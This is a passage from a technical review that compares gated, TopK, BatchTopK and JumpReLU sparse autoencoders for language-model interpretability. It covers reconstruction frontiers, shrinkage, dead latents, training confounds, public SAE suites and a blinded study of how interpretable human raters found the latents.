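| Gemma-7B, layer 20, attention output | 32.6 | 14.8 | 85.95% | 85.85% | 0.802 | 1.003 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16, MLP output | 79.8 | 38.3 | 78.44% | 78.41% | 0.919 | 0.993 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 4, attention output | 62.1 | 24.7 | 90.96% | 90.94% | 0.930 | 1.007 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 4, residual stream | 79.1 | 49.0 | 99.27% | 99.37% | 0.983 | 0.998 |

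In the first five pairs, the gated SAE used between 40% and 48% as many active latents as the baseline. In the last pair, it used 62% as many. This fits the paper's claim that, at many sites, gated SAEs need half as many active latents for the same loss recovered.

At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, gated SAEs also raised the language model's loss less than baseline SAEs with a similar L0. On the residual stream, the baseline raised the loss by 0.486 at an L0 of 27.8, and the gated SAE raised it by 0.251 at an L0 of 28.0. On the MLP output, with an L0 of about 24.5, the increases were 0.025 for the baseline and 0.018 for the gated SAE.

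These differences are larger than the variation between similar runs, at least where the tables include such runs. Three gated SAEs trained on the layer 20 residual stream with the same λ and learning rate recovered between 98.53% and 98.62% of the loss, compared with 97.15% for the baseline of similar sparsity.

The paper also reports a small study in which people rated latents from the two designs about equally interpretable.

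### Measured shrinkage

The last two columns of the table show the shrinkage the gate was meant to remove. A γ of 0.802 means the baseline's reconstructions would fit best if scaled up by about 25%. The gated SAEs in the table would need a correction of less than 1%.

In the baselines, a stronger penalty causes more shrinkage. Among the six baselines on the frontier for Gemma's layer 20 residual stream, γ was 0.773 at the largest λ and 0.874 at the smallest. The ten gated SAEs for that site had γ values between 0.997 and 1.04. The baselines' shrinkage was especially strong at the attention outputs of layers 6, 13 and 20, where γ ranged from 0.715 to 0.895.

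On Gemma's layer 6 residual stream, seven of the nine baselines had a γ above 1, the highest at 1.61. In each of the nine, fewer than 40% of the latents were live. The highest values in the Gemma tables were 2.18 for a baseline and 2.56 for a gated SAE, both with a small λ. An L1 penalty pulls activations down, so something else must have caused reconstructions twice as long as they should be. The paper's claim about shrinkage is therefore limited to "typical hyper-parameter ranges".

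### Sites with no clear gain

The main text claims a Pareto improvement at every site, but the appendix claims one only for the fifteen Pythia sites. For Gemma, the appendix reports that gated SAEs did better at all but one of the MLP and residual stream sites, without naming the exception or mentioning the attention outputs.

The exception is probably the MLP output at layer 27. The best baseline there recovered 95.05% of the loss with an L0 of 20.5, while a gated SAE with an L0 of 20.3 recovered 94.14%. Training went badly for both designs at this site. That baseline had only about 3,400 live latents and the gated SAE about 7,600, so the comparison is between two large dictionaries whose latents were mostly dead.

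On the residual stream at layer 27, gated SAEs were much better than baselines but still poor. The best baseline recovered 61.84% of the loss with an L0 of 63.4, while the best gated SAE recovered 90.26% with an L0 of 54.4. That gated SAE still raised the model's loss by 0.97, almost four times as much as the layer 20 SAE with an L0 of 28.0. Between 1% and 3% of the baselines' latents were live, compared with roughly 30% of the gated SAEs' latents.

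At the attention output of layer 27, all gated and baseline SAEs recovered more than 100% of the loss because of the data mismatch described earlier. The gated SAEs scored between 100% and 106%, and a baseline SAE had the highest score, 127%, but a higher score at this site does not indicate a better reconstruction.

The other attention sites in Gemma are hard to judge for a different reason. Zeroing the attention output at layer 13 raises the loss by only 0.014, so a tiny change in loss greatly changes the percentage recovered. One gated SAE with an L0 of 13.2 recovered 76.64%, and another with an L0 of 28.1 recovered 63.78%, although their losses differed by 0.0018. At layer 20, the gated advantage is clear below an L0 of about 100. Above that, a baseline SAE with an L0 of 148.6 recovered 95.01%, slightly more than the 94.71% recovered by a gated SAE with an L0 of 178.0.

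The gated results for Gemma also include four rows with a negative L0, presumably a recording error, since an average count cannot be negative. All four come from runs with a very small λ, far from the sparse SAEs that matter for the comparison.

### Learning rates and loss scaling

The baseline and gated SAEs differed in their training as well as in the gate. On Pythia and Gemma, the baselines used a learning rate of 0.001 or 0.00075, while the gated SAEs used 0.0003. The team also divided the baselines' squared error by the average length of the activation vectors, hoping that good settings would carry over from one site to another.

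The scaling should not matter. If c is the average length, then minimising

‖x − x̂‖² / c + λ ‖f(x)‖₁

gives the same solution as minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + cλ ‖f(x)‖₁

because the second expression is c times the first. With Adam, a constant factor on the whole loss has almost no effect on training either. The scaling therefore only changes which value of λ produces a given SAE, and the comparison goes by L0.

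The learning rate is a more serious concern. When Leo Gao asked about it on the forum, Arthur Conmy replied that the team had not searched further because they had seen no noticeable difference between the frontiers at 0.001 and 0.00075 on the larger models.

Individual runs differed between the two rates, but not in a consistent direction. On Gemma's layer 13 residual stream with a λ of 0.00005, the run at the higher rate recovered 98.71% of the loss at an L0 of 29.5, and the run at the lower rate recovered 97.69% at 22.2. On the layer 20 residual stream with a λ of 0.00003, the run at the higher rate recovered 90.71% at an L0 of 25.2, and the run at the lower rate recovered 96.43% at 39.1. No baseline on Pythia or Gemma used 0.0003, so we cannot tell how a baseline would have done at the gated SAEs' rate.

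The GELU-1L result is the best reply to this objection. Both designs used a learning rate of 0.0003, which was chosen to suit the baseline, and the gated SAEs still had the better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction fidelity. But the result covers only one site in a one-layer model.

### Dead latents in the baselines

The share of live latents in the Gemma baselines ranged from 0.6% to 99.9%. Outside layer 27, fewer than half the latents were live in 26 of the 73 baselines in the tables, compared with 3 of the 74 gated SAEs. Conmy's forum comment that, apart from layer 27, the Gemma SAEs "didn't have much feature death at all" is therefore true of the gated SAEs but not of many of the baselines.

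Differences in the number of live latents undermine the attempt to equalise the designs by width. On Gemma's layer 6 residual stream, no baseline had more than about 76,000 live latents, while most of the gated SAEs had over 120,000. One gated SAE there recovered 97.9% of the loss with an L0 of 4.3, while a baseline that recovered the same share had an L0 of 25.4. Because most of that baseline's dictionary was dead, the sixfold gain is weak evidence about the effect of the gate itself.

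The extra width may even have hurt some baselines. For Pythia's layer 16 residual stream, the best baseline SAE with 196,608 latents kept about 19,500 alive, while the best with 49,152 kept 33,600. But width does not always have this effect. Conmy mentioned unpublished SAEs with 524,000 latents for Pythia's MLP outputs in which fewer than 5% were dead.

The gated SAEs and the baselines were trained with slightly different recipes, and the baselines' higher learning rate may have contributed to their dead latents. If gated SAEs keep more latents alive under the same recipe, that is a practical advantage.

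The six pairs above show that dead latents cannot account for the whole gain. Another pair, for Pythia's layer 16 attention output, also supports this. A gated SAE with 32,768 latents recovered 81.80% of the loss at an L0 of 20.8, while a baseline with 196,608 latents recovered 81.78% at an L0 of 63.0. The baseline had more than four times as many live latents and still needed three times as many active ones. It seems fair to credit the gated design, including its loss and training settings, with roughly halving L0 at sites where both designs trained well, and to doubt the larger reductions at other sites.

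### Pruning weak activations

Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not try pruning the baselines' weak activations after training, though they accept that this easy fix could close some of the gap. To match the gated autoencoders in the first five pairs above, a baseline would have to lose more than half of its active latents with no drop in loss recovered. Pruning alone may not achieve that, but the question remains open without a count of how many activations are weak.

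### Correcting the magnitudes of a frozen baseline

To find out how much of the gain comes from removing shrinkage alone, the team used the magnitude correction mentioned earlier, which they call "baseline + rescale & shift". They trained a baseline SAE on GELU-1L, froze its weights, and applied the learned scales and shifts to the encoder's output before estimating how strong an active latent should be.

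The result has the same architecture as a tied gated SAE, with the frozen encoder as the gate path and r_mag and b_mag as the new parameters. It uses the baseline's encoder and decoder directions, so it can improve on the baseline only through better magnitudes.

The correction removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to gated SAEs of equal width remained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the gated design also learns better encoder and decoder directions.

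The experiment shows that correcting shrinkage in a finished baseline is not enough to match a gated SAE. But the frozen baseline also keeps its old biases, and these determine which latents are active on a given input. The gated SAE's remaining advantage could therefore come from better thresholds as well as better directions, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

Correcting the magnitudes does not settle the question of pruning either, because it raises loss recovered at about the same L0, whereas pruning lowers L0 at about the same loss recovered. A baseline could use both, but the team did not test the combination.

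### Replacing the encoder with a search

A second experiment, the greedy search mentioned earlier, tests the dictionary separately from the encoder. It keeps a trained SAE's decoder directions but uses a stronger algorithm to choose among them.

For an activation x, a dictionary D and a limit of k directions, the algorithm looks for strengths α that minimise

‖x − Dα‖²

with at most k of the strengths above zero and none below. (We can subtract the decoder bias from x first.) Since an exact solution is out of reach, the team used gradient pursuit, a greedy method that Blumensath and Davies published in 2008.

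Gradient pursuit approximates orthogonal matching pursuit with less computation. Both methods start with no directions and treat the whole activation as unexplained. In each round they add the direction that best matches the unexplained part, then adjust the strengths of all the directions chosen so far. Orthogonal matching pursuit solves for the best strengths exactly, while gradient pursuit takes a single step towards them. That step requires only matrix multiplications, so it runs well on the chips used for training.

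The three-latent gated SAE from the section on the encoder shows what such a search can gain. Its decoder directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.28, 0.96) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same vectors as its rows, and a gate opens when the product of its row and the input exceeds 1. The encoder was exactly right for 2d₁ alone. Now let the input be

x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.28, 0.96)

The products are 2.28, 1.56 and −2.14, so the encoder opens the correct two gates. But the directions overlap, so each latent also responds to the other's concept. The encoder returns strengths of 2.28 and 1.56 instead of 2 and 1, and the squared error is 0.48.

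Both pursuit methods begin with d₁ at a strength of 2.28. This leaves (0, 0.96) unexplained, which d₂ matches best. Orthogonal matching pursuit then solves for the two strengths together and finds 2 and 1, with no error. Gradient pursuit takes its single step, which gives strengths of 2.28 and 0.92 and a squared error of 0.07.

By this measure the gated dictionaries had only the small advantage described earlier, but the encoders differed more. For each design, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran gradient pursuit with the best dictionary at different values of k and compared the resulting frontier with that of the trained SAEs. The gap between the two frontiers was much smaller for the gated SAEs. Baseline SAEs with corrected magnitudes still had a larger gap, so shrinkage alone does not explain the difference.

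Taken with the first experiment, this suggests that much of the gain comes from the encoder. The best baseline dictionary allowed nearly as good a reconstruction as the best gated one, but the baseline encoders used it less effectively. At low L0, however, the gated dictionaries were consistently better, as we would expect if a strong L1 penalty distorts the directions a baseline learns.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat gradient pursuit as a practical upper limit on what an encoder could achieve. The limit is not strict, because a greedy search can miss the best combination. They leave open whether an encoder *should* approach this limit, given Bricken and colleagues' reasons for preferring a weak encoder, and consider this an important question for future work.

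### The amortisation gap

An SAE's encoder computes its answer in one pass, which is a form of amortised inference. The SAE learns a fixed function during training and applies it to every activation, rather than running a new search for each input. The amortisation gap is the accuracy this loses compared with a better search on each input.

Some loss is unavoidable in an encoder of this kind because its fixed rows cannot be optimal for every combination of latents, whereas a search can adjust to the combination it finds. The gate determines which latents are active, but it does not adjust one latent's magnitude when another is also active.

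Solari (2026), in *Corrected Block Sparse Spectral Optimization*, cites O'Neill and colleagues (2025) for identifying such a gap between simple encoders and more accurate sparse inference. Solari's preprint, in a version dated October 2026, is about a different method, sparse principal component analysis, which is used to find a few directions that explain a dataset, each built from only some of the measured variables.

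It is relevant here because it separates selection from estimation. A soft threshold first selects the variables for a component and, as in the Lasso, also shrinks their weights. A second stage keeps the selection and recalculates the weights without the threshold. Solari shows that a published version of the method wrongly scales the weights to length 1 before dropping the unselected variables. If the weights are (3, 4) and only the first variable is selected, this gives (0.6, 0), which is shorter than length 1. Dropping the second variable before scaling gives (1, 0).

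Solari also reports that his components reconstructed activations from GPT-2 small better than an SAE of the same width with an L1 penalty, by about 8 points of R². This is weak evidence about SAE encoders because sparsity in his method limits how many variables a component uses, not how many components are active on an input.

The same separation would help explain the gated SAE's advantage. For each input, we could keep the latents that an SAE's encoder selects and recalculate only their strengths, using non-negative least squares. The drop in error would measure how badly the encoder estimates strengths. To measure how badly it selects latents, we could take the remaining error and subtract the error of the best set of the same size, found by a full search.

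Neither of the 2024 experiments makes this distinction. Gradient pursuit changes both which latents are selected and their strengths. Rescaling and shifting keeps the selection but applies the same correction to a latent on every input. In the example, latent 1 should be 2 both when the encoder returns 2 and when it returns 2.28, and no scale and shift can do this without giving the latent the same strength on every input. Recalculating the strengths for each input would correct them exactly, since the encoder had already selected the right latents.

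## TopK and JumpReLU as alternatives to the gate

In June 2024, less than two months after the gated SAE appeared, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a simpler way to stop the L1 penalty from distorting activations: dropping the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the K strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. In July, the gated SAE team introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which compute the same function as a tied gated SAE but learn the threshold more directly.

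### Selection by rank

The TopK encoder is

f(x) = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec))

and its main training loss is the squared reconstruction error alone. Makhzani and Frey had proposed this kind of network in 2013 as the k-sparse autoencoder. Gao and colleagues' code also applies a ReLU, in case one of the K largest values is negative, but at reasonable values of K this almost never happens and the training curves look the same without it.

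The earlier dictionary, with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.28, 0.96) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), shows how the rule works. On the input 2d₁ = (2, 0), the encoder products are 2, 0.56 and −1.2. K = 1 keeps only latent 1, at its correct strength of 2, and the encoder needs no bias to remove the interference. On the input 2d₁ + d₂, the products are 2.28, 1.56 and −2.14, and K = 1 drops latent 2 although its concept is present, which gives a squared error of 0.92. K = 2 selects the right latents for the second input but keeps the false 0.56 on the first, so no single K suits both inputs. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation and say they would ideally constrain the average number of active latents instead.

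In a TopK SAE, K fixes L0 exactly. A researcher who wants an L0 of 32 sets K to 32, whereas finding the right λ for a baseline or gated SAE takes several training runs. This made it practical for Gao and colleagues to measure how reconstruction error depends jointly on dictionary size and sparsity. They also found that, at K = 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error.

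TopK SAEs still need protection against dead latents. A latent outside the top K gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so one that never ranks high enough never changes. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests. Two changes prevented most of this. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added a loss term, known as AuxK, that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones miss. If e = x − x̂ is the error on an input, the strongest of the dead latents produce a reconstruction ê of that error, and training adds a small multiple of

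‖e − ê‖²

to the loss. A latent counts as dead here after 10 million tokens without activating. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in the SAE with 16 million latents that the team trained on GPT-4. AuxK serves a different purpose from the auxiliary loss of a gated SAE, which trains the gates of latents that are already in use.

Gao and colleagues separated selection from estimation in baseline and TopK SAEs by keeping the latents each encoder selected and recalculating only their strengths, with non-negative least squares. The strengths rose on average in baseline SAEs, as expected from shrinkage, while the changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and went in no consistent direction. Recalculation improved the reconstructions of both designs but closed only part of the gap between them. The rest of TopK's advantage must therefore come from selecting better latents or from a better dictionary,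 which agrees with what the magnitude correction suggested about gated SAEs.

How TopK compared with gated SAEs depended on the measure. On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than baseline and ProLU SAEs at the same L0 and about the same error as gated SAEs. With 131,072 latents, TopK raised the language model's loss less than any of them. This held even among SAEs with the same reconstruction error and an L0 of 128, which suggests that TopK's errors lay in directions that mattered less to the model's predictions.

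### A budget for the whole batch

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) removed the fixed number of active latents per input. For a batch of n inputs, its encoder keeps the n × K largest activations across the whole batch. Keeping three activations across the two inputs in the example above selects 2.28, 2 and 1.56. This gives one latent to the first input and two to the second, which is correct for both.

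During training, an input's active latents therefore depend on the other inputs in its batch. To avoid this when the SAE is in use, Bussmann and colleagues average the smallest surviving activation from each of several batches to get a threshold θ. The trained SAE then applies a JumpReLU with the same threshold θ to every latent. During training, they use the AuxK term with its usual settings of 512 dead latents and a weight of 1/32.

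"BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" compares BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, at K = 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK generally reconstructed better than TopK and did less damage to the model's predictions. With BatchTopK, some inputs activated one latent and others more than 80. Many of the inputs with few active latents came from the start-of-text marker, which carries little information. BatchTopK also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every K, but it did less damage to the predictions only at K = 16.

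The comparison by Bussmann and colleagues may understate JumpReLU's performance, because they trained on 1 billion tokens at a learning rate of 0.0003, whereas JumpReLU's developers used 8 billion tokens and a rate of 0.00007. The comparison did not include gated SAEs.

### Training a threshold directly

A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold:

f(x) = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

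Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the SAE with the penalty that the 2023 designs had to avoid:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f(x)‖₀

On a single input, this loss has no useful gradient with respect to the threshold. As with ProLU, the loss stays flat as the threshold changes until the latent switches on or off, and then it jumps.

The average loss over many inputs has no such jumps. Raising a latent's threshold from 0.60 to 0.61 switches it off on every input whose pre-activation lies between those two values, and the share of such inputs grows smoothly with the size of the step. On each of them the penalty falls by λ, and the squared error rises by whatever amount the latent had been removing. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

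(E[J | z = θ] − λ) × p(θ)

Here z is the latent's pre-activation, p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and J is the squared error that the latent removes when it is active at strength θ. If latents at the threshold remove more than λ on average, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold, so more of them become active. The threshold settles where a barely active latent removes λ on average.

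Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope from a batch with a straight-through estimator. The forward pass applies the true step, and the backward pass uses a substitute for its derivative. When z lies within a window of width ε centred on the threshold θ, the slope with respect to θ is set to −θ/ε for the latent's output and −1/ε for its contribution to the count. Outside the window, both slopes are zero.

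Suppose a single latent measures the true strength exactly, and strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 2, with λ = 0.25 and a threshold of θ = 0.6. At the threshold, the latent removes 0.6² = 0.36 of squared error and the density of strengths is 0.5, so the true slope is (0.36 − 0.25) × 0.5 = 0.055.

In a batch of 4,000 inputs with ε = 0.1, about 200 fall in the window from 0.55 to 0.65. In the upper half of the window, the latent is active and leaves no error, so the reconstruction term is zero. In the lower half, the latent is off and the error is z, so the term is 2 × 0.6 × z, which averages 0.69. The mean over the whole window is therefore 0.345. Subtracting λ and multiplying by the estimated density, 200/(4,000 × 0.1) = 0.5, gives 0.0475.

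With ε = 0.01 the estimate would average about 0.054, much closer to the true slope, but it would use only about 20 inputs and vary more from batch to batch. Widening the window therefore reduces noise but adds bias. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that their estimator is a form of kernel density estimation, which estimates a density from the samples near a point and has the same tradeoff. They used ε = 0.001, with activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1, and found that this value worked across models, layers and sites. Windows with smoother edges gave similar results.

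Taggart's ProLU also relied on invented gradients. ProLU's apply whenever a latent is active, however far it is above the threshold, whereas the JumpReLU gradient approximates a real slope. ProLU, tied gated and JumpReLU SAEs all compute the same kind of function, yet the ProLU SAEs reconstructed less well than the gated ones in Gao and colleagues' tests, so the training method matters as well as the function's shape.

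The estimator also works with other penalties. Bussmann and colleagues object that a researcher who wants a particular L0 from a JumpReLU SAE has to find it by costly tuning. The JumpReLU paper already contains a remedy, which replaces the penalty with

λ (‖f(x)‖₀ / T − 1)²

where T is the desired number of active latents. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way ended close to their targets, and their frontier was similar to that of the ordinary loss.

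### One latent under the two penalties

For an isolated latent of true strength a, the gate of a gated SAE opens when a exceeds λ/2. With the L0 penalty of a JumpReLU SAE, leaving the latent out adds a² to the loss and including it adds λ, so including it is better when a² exceeds λ. If λ is 1 for the gated SAE and 0.25 for the JumpReLU SAE, both thresholds are 1/2, and both SAEs output a above it. The L0 penalty therefore has no advantage over the gated SAE in this simple case.

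The gate and JumpReLU can differ when latents interfere. Training sets a gate's bias based on an average over all the inputs that open the gate, including strong inputs far above the threshold. If an overlapping latent raises the gate's pre-activation on strong inputs, training lowers the bias to compensate, and the gate then stays shut on some weaker inputs that have no overlap. A JumpReLU threshold depends only on inputs near the threshold.

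The penalties also act on different parameters. In a tied gated SAE, the L1 penalty affects encoder rows that the magnitude path shares. In a JumpReLU SAE, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, so only the reconstruction error trains the encoder's rows and biases. The same is true of a TopK SAE, apart from the AuxK term. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not test how much each of these differences contributes.

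### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. They trained each design at several levels of sparsity on each of the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31. They measured accuracy mainly by delta LM loss, on about 2 million tokens.

JumpReLU SAEs consistently raised the model's loss less than gated SAEs with the same L0, and they did at least as well as TopK SAEs, often slightly better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also measured the fraction of variance unexplained. They call JumpReLU "a mild improvement" over the existing methods, taking into account that it is also more efficient to train.

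This comparison is fairer in some respects than the one in the first gated SAE study. All the designs used the same learning rate, 0.00007, and the same number of latents. Equal width favours the gated SAE, if anything, because it takes the most compute per training step. But the learning rate was about a quarter of what the first study used for gated SAEs, and the momentum setting came from tests on JumpReLU SAEs.

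Dead latents do not fully explain the gated SAEs' lower accuracy. With the original gated loss, about 40% of latents at layer 20 were dead despite resampling, but the version with the penalty weighted by decoder length, which avoided dead latents, had about the same frontier. This version also let the auxiliary loss train the decoder, which had hurt performance in the earlier test on GELU-1L. Because the two changes were made together here, the separate effect of training the decoder this way is unknown.

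The published results cover a single language model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results, and invite replications on other model families.

In June 2024, before JumpReLU SAEs appeared, Anthropic independently compared gated, TopK and L1-trained SAEs. Gated and TopK SAEs performed about equally well, and both had much lower reconstruction error than L1-trained SAEs at the same L0. The researchers tuned the two newer designs less than the L1 baseline and trained TopK without AuxK, so their advantage may have been larger than measured.

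In these comparisons, every team except Anthropic's ranked its own new design at or near the top. Gao and colleagues favoured TopK, Bussmann and colleagues BatchTopK, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues JumpReLU. The JumpReLU result is the most persuasive of the three as evidence against the gate, because the gate was that team's own earlier design. The evidence that all these methods improve on the baseline is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking among them.

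### Latents that are active on many tokens

Gated SAEs did better than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on one measure, the number of latents that were active very often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured how often each latent was active across 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Gated SAEs had fewer latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, though this difference almost disappeared in the sparsest SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs never had clearly more of these latents than TopK SAEs. With a cutoff of 1%, gated SAEs had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more where L0 was high.

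Anthropic's comparison shows a similar pattern. These are its counts of frequent latents:

| Design | L0 | Active on over 1% of tokens | Active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Baseline | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Anthropic states that both new designs have more dense latents than the baseline, but for the gated SAE this is true only at the lower cutoff. At the higher cutoff, the gated SAE had the fewest of all, and even the TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 had almost seven times as many.

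The kind of penalty may explain the difference. Suppose a latent has a strength of 10 on half of all tokens. In a gated SAE with λ = 1, its gate's pre-activation is 9.5 on those tokens, which adds 4.75 to the average penalty. An L0 penalty with λ = 0.25 gives the same threshold, but the latent adds only 0.125 to the average penalty. A strong and frequent latent therefore incurs a large penalty in a gated SAE and a small one in a JumpReLU SAE. Anthropic had considered a similar explanation for the frequent latents under its tanh penalty but could not confirm it.

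Frequent latents matter because many of them are hard to interpret. In a TopK SAE with K = 100, Anthropic found dozens that were active on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. At K = 20, in an SAE with 256,000 latents, the most frequent ones did not look like a problem. Anthropic concluded that researchers should aim for a lower L0. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that a low L0 makes latents mix several concepts, so lowering K to avoid uninterpretable frequent latents may cause this other problem.

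Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that changing the loss to remove frequent latents might push JumpReLU's frontier back towards that of gated SAEs, which may already be close to the best possible without such latents. If so, part of JumpReLU's better reconstruction comes from latents that researchers would prefer not to have.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) removed the frequent latents from JumpReLU SAEs by adding a penalty on frequency. A latent's frequency is the average over a batch of its zeros and ones, which record whether it is active on each token, so the estimator that trains an L0 penalty can also train this one. With a strong penalty, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens. Comparing frontiers with and without the penalty would test Rajamanoharan and colleagues' suggestion.

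### The designs side by side

The extra parameters below are relative to a baseline SAE with M latents, and the gated encoder is the tied version.

| | Baseline | Gated | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets sparsity | λ on the sum of activations | λ on the sum of positive gate pre-activations | K, exactly | λ on the number of active latents, or a target L0 |
| Decoder passes per training step | one | two | one, plus AuxK on dead latents | one |
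| Other training cost | none | none | finding the K largest values | none |
| Extra parameters | none | 2M | none | M |
| Shrinkage | yes | little at typical settings | none detected | no penalty on strength |
| Dead latents | resampling, with mixed success | resampling, or a penalty weighted by decoder length | few with AuxK | few without special measures |
| Latents active on over 10% of tokens, Gemma 2 9B | not tested | fewest | most, or level with JumpReLU | more than gated |

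Finding the K largest values takes a modest amount of compute in practice. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a fast approximate method for their TopK SAEs, and it performed about as well as exact selection.

### What the public suites use

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model is expensive, so many researchers use published collections. Gao and colleagues released TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small with their paper. In the summer of 2024, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, with JumpReLU SAEs for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model. According to Google DeepMind (2024), it contained more than 400 SAEs and 30 million latents. Google DeepMind said it chose JumpReLU because it is difficult to balance detecting features against estimating their strength, which was also the original argument for the gate.

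Llama Scope, a 2024 suite of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with 32,000 or 128,000 latents each, also uses JumpReLU, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues kept JumpReLU, partly for its slightly better frontier and partly because it lets them penalise frequency directly. They replaced the plain L0 penalty with a squared penalty around a target, similar to the formula above. They also used Matryoshka training, in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must also reconstruct the activations.

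TopK also remains in use. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team released TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with K set to 50 or 100 and up to about 128,000 latents. The team used an auxiliary loss with a weight of 1/32, following Gao and colleagues, and reports that almost all the SAEs finished training with a negligible number of dead latents. It also had to discard activation vectors of extreme length, which made training unstable and occurred mostly on the first token of a text.

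The SAEs in these recent suites still have an L0 below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests favoured. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports, citing the model cards, that the least sparse SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have a target L0 of 60 to 150.

Anthropic has also moved to JumpReLU, with changes of its own. The recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 lets the straight-through gradient reach all the SAE's parameters, where Rajamanoharan and colleagues had restricted it to the thresholds. In place of the L0 penalty it uses a tanh penalty weighted by decoder length:

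λ Σᵢ tanh(4 fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖)

When a latent's decoder direction has length 1, an activation of 1 already adds 99.9% of the maximum penalty. Anthropic had abandoned its first tanh penalty, which produced latents that activate often, but its June comparison had made these latents seem less worrying in large, sparse dictionaries. The recipe also includes a small penalty on latents that do not activate, which Anthropic found extremely helpful against dead latents. Anthropic had not tested most of these choices separately.

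None of these suites uses a gated encoder, although several of the gated SAE's developers worked on both Gemma Scope releases. McDougall and colleagues, who made the second release, write that they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" than about tracing circuits or debugging strange behaviour in models.

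## Tests of interpretability and downstream use

A better frontier does not guarantee latents that are easier to understand or more useful. Anthropic's first tanh penalty, for example, improved the frontier but made latents harder to interpret. Researchers have therefore also asked people and language models to rate the latents of gated SAEs, and tested the latents on small tasks.

### The blinded rating study of 2024

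Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate latents from gated and baseline SAEs for Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. For Pythia-2.8B, five raters each judged one latent from each type of SAE at each of 15 sites, for a total of 150. For Gemma-7B, seven raters covered 12 sites. Six of them judged one latent per SAE and the seventh judged two, for a total of 192.

For each latent, the rater saw a histogram of its activations, the output tokens it most promoted and suppressed, and sample texts on which it was active at various strengths. The rater looked for an explanation of the latent's behaviour, especially on the texts that activated it most, and answered No, Maybe or Yes to whether it was interpretable. The latents came in random order, with no indication of their SAE, site or layer, except that the attention latents of Gemma-7B came in a separate batch, so the raters knew their site.

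To compare the designs, the team counted No as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2. They paired each gated rating with a baseline rating by the same person for the same model, layer and site, so that a strict rater or a difficult site would affect both equally. The mean difference was 0.13 in favour of the gated SAEs, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. (One figure caption gives the level as 95%, but the description of the calculation gives 90%.) A one-sided test of whether gated latents rated higher gave p = 0.06. Neither model shows a clear difference by itself, since the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia-2.8B and from −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma-7B.

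With 171 pairs, a mean difference of 0.13 is a net gain of about 22 steps on the scale, as if 22 latents had moved from Maybe to Yes. Nearly all of it comes from the MLP outputs:

| Site | Mean difference | Interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention output | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

The MLP result remains significant after correcting for the three sites tested (corrected p ≈ 0.009). The evidence that the sites differ is weaker (p = 0.047). If they do, better reconstruction alone cannot explain the MLP result, because gated SAEs also reconstructed the residual stream much better at a given sparsity, and their latents were rated no higher there.

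All the raters were authors or colleagues with experience of reading SAE latents. Blinding prevents them from favouring their own design, provided they could not recognise it. The histogram might sometimes have revealed the design, because a gated latent with a positive threshold never has an activation between zero and that threshold, which leaves a gap that an experienced rater could notice. Nothing suggests that this happened, but using outside raters and removing the histogram would have ruled it out. The raters also seem to have applied different standards (p = 0.01), although they saw different mixtures of the two models, which makes this comparison harder to interpret.

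The rating task may also have understated the gate's benefit, because the raters mostly judged the strongest activations and a better threshold mainly removes weak ones. The study is reasonable evidence that gated SAEs achieve their better frontier without making latents less interpretable. It is weaker evidence that the latents' explanations are right, since nobody tested the written explanations on new texts.

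### Ratings of gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents

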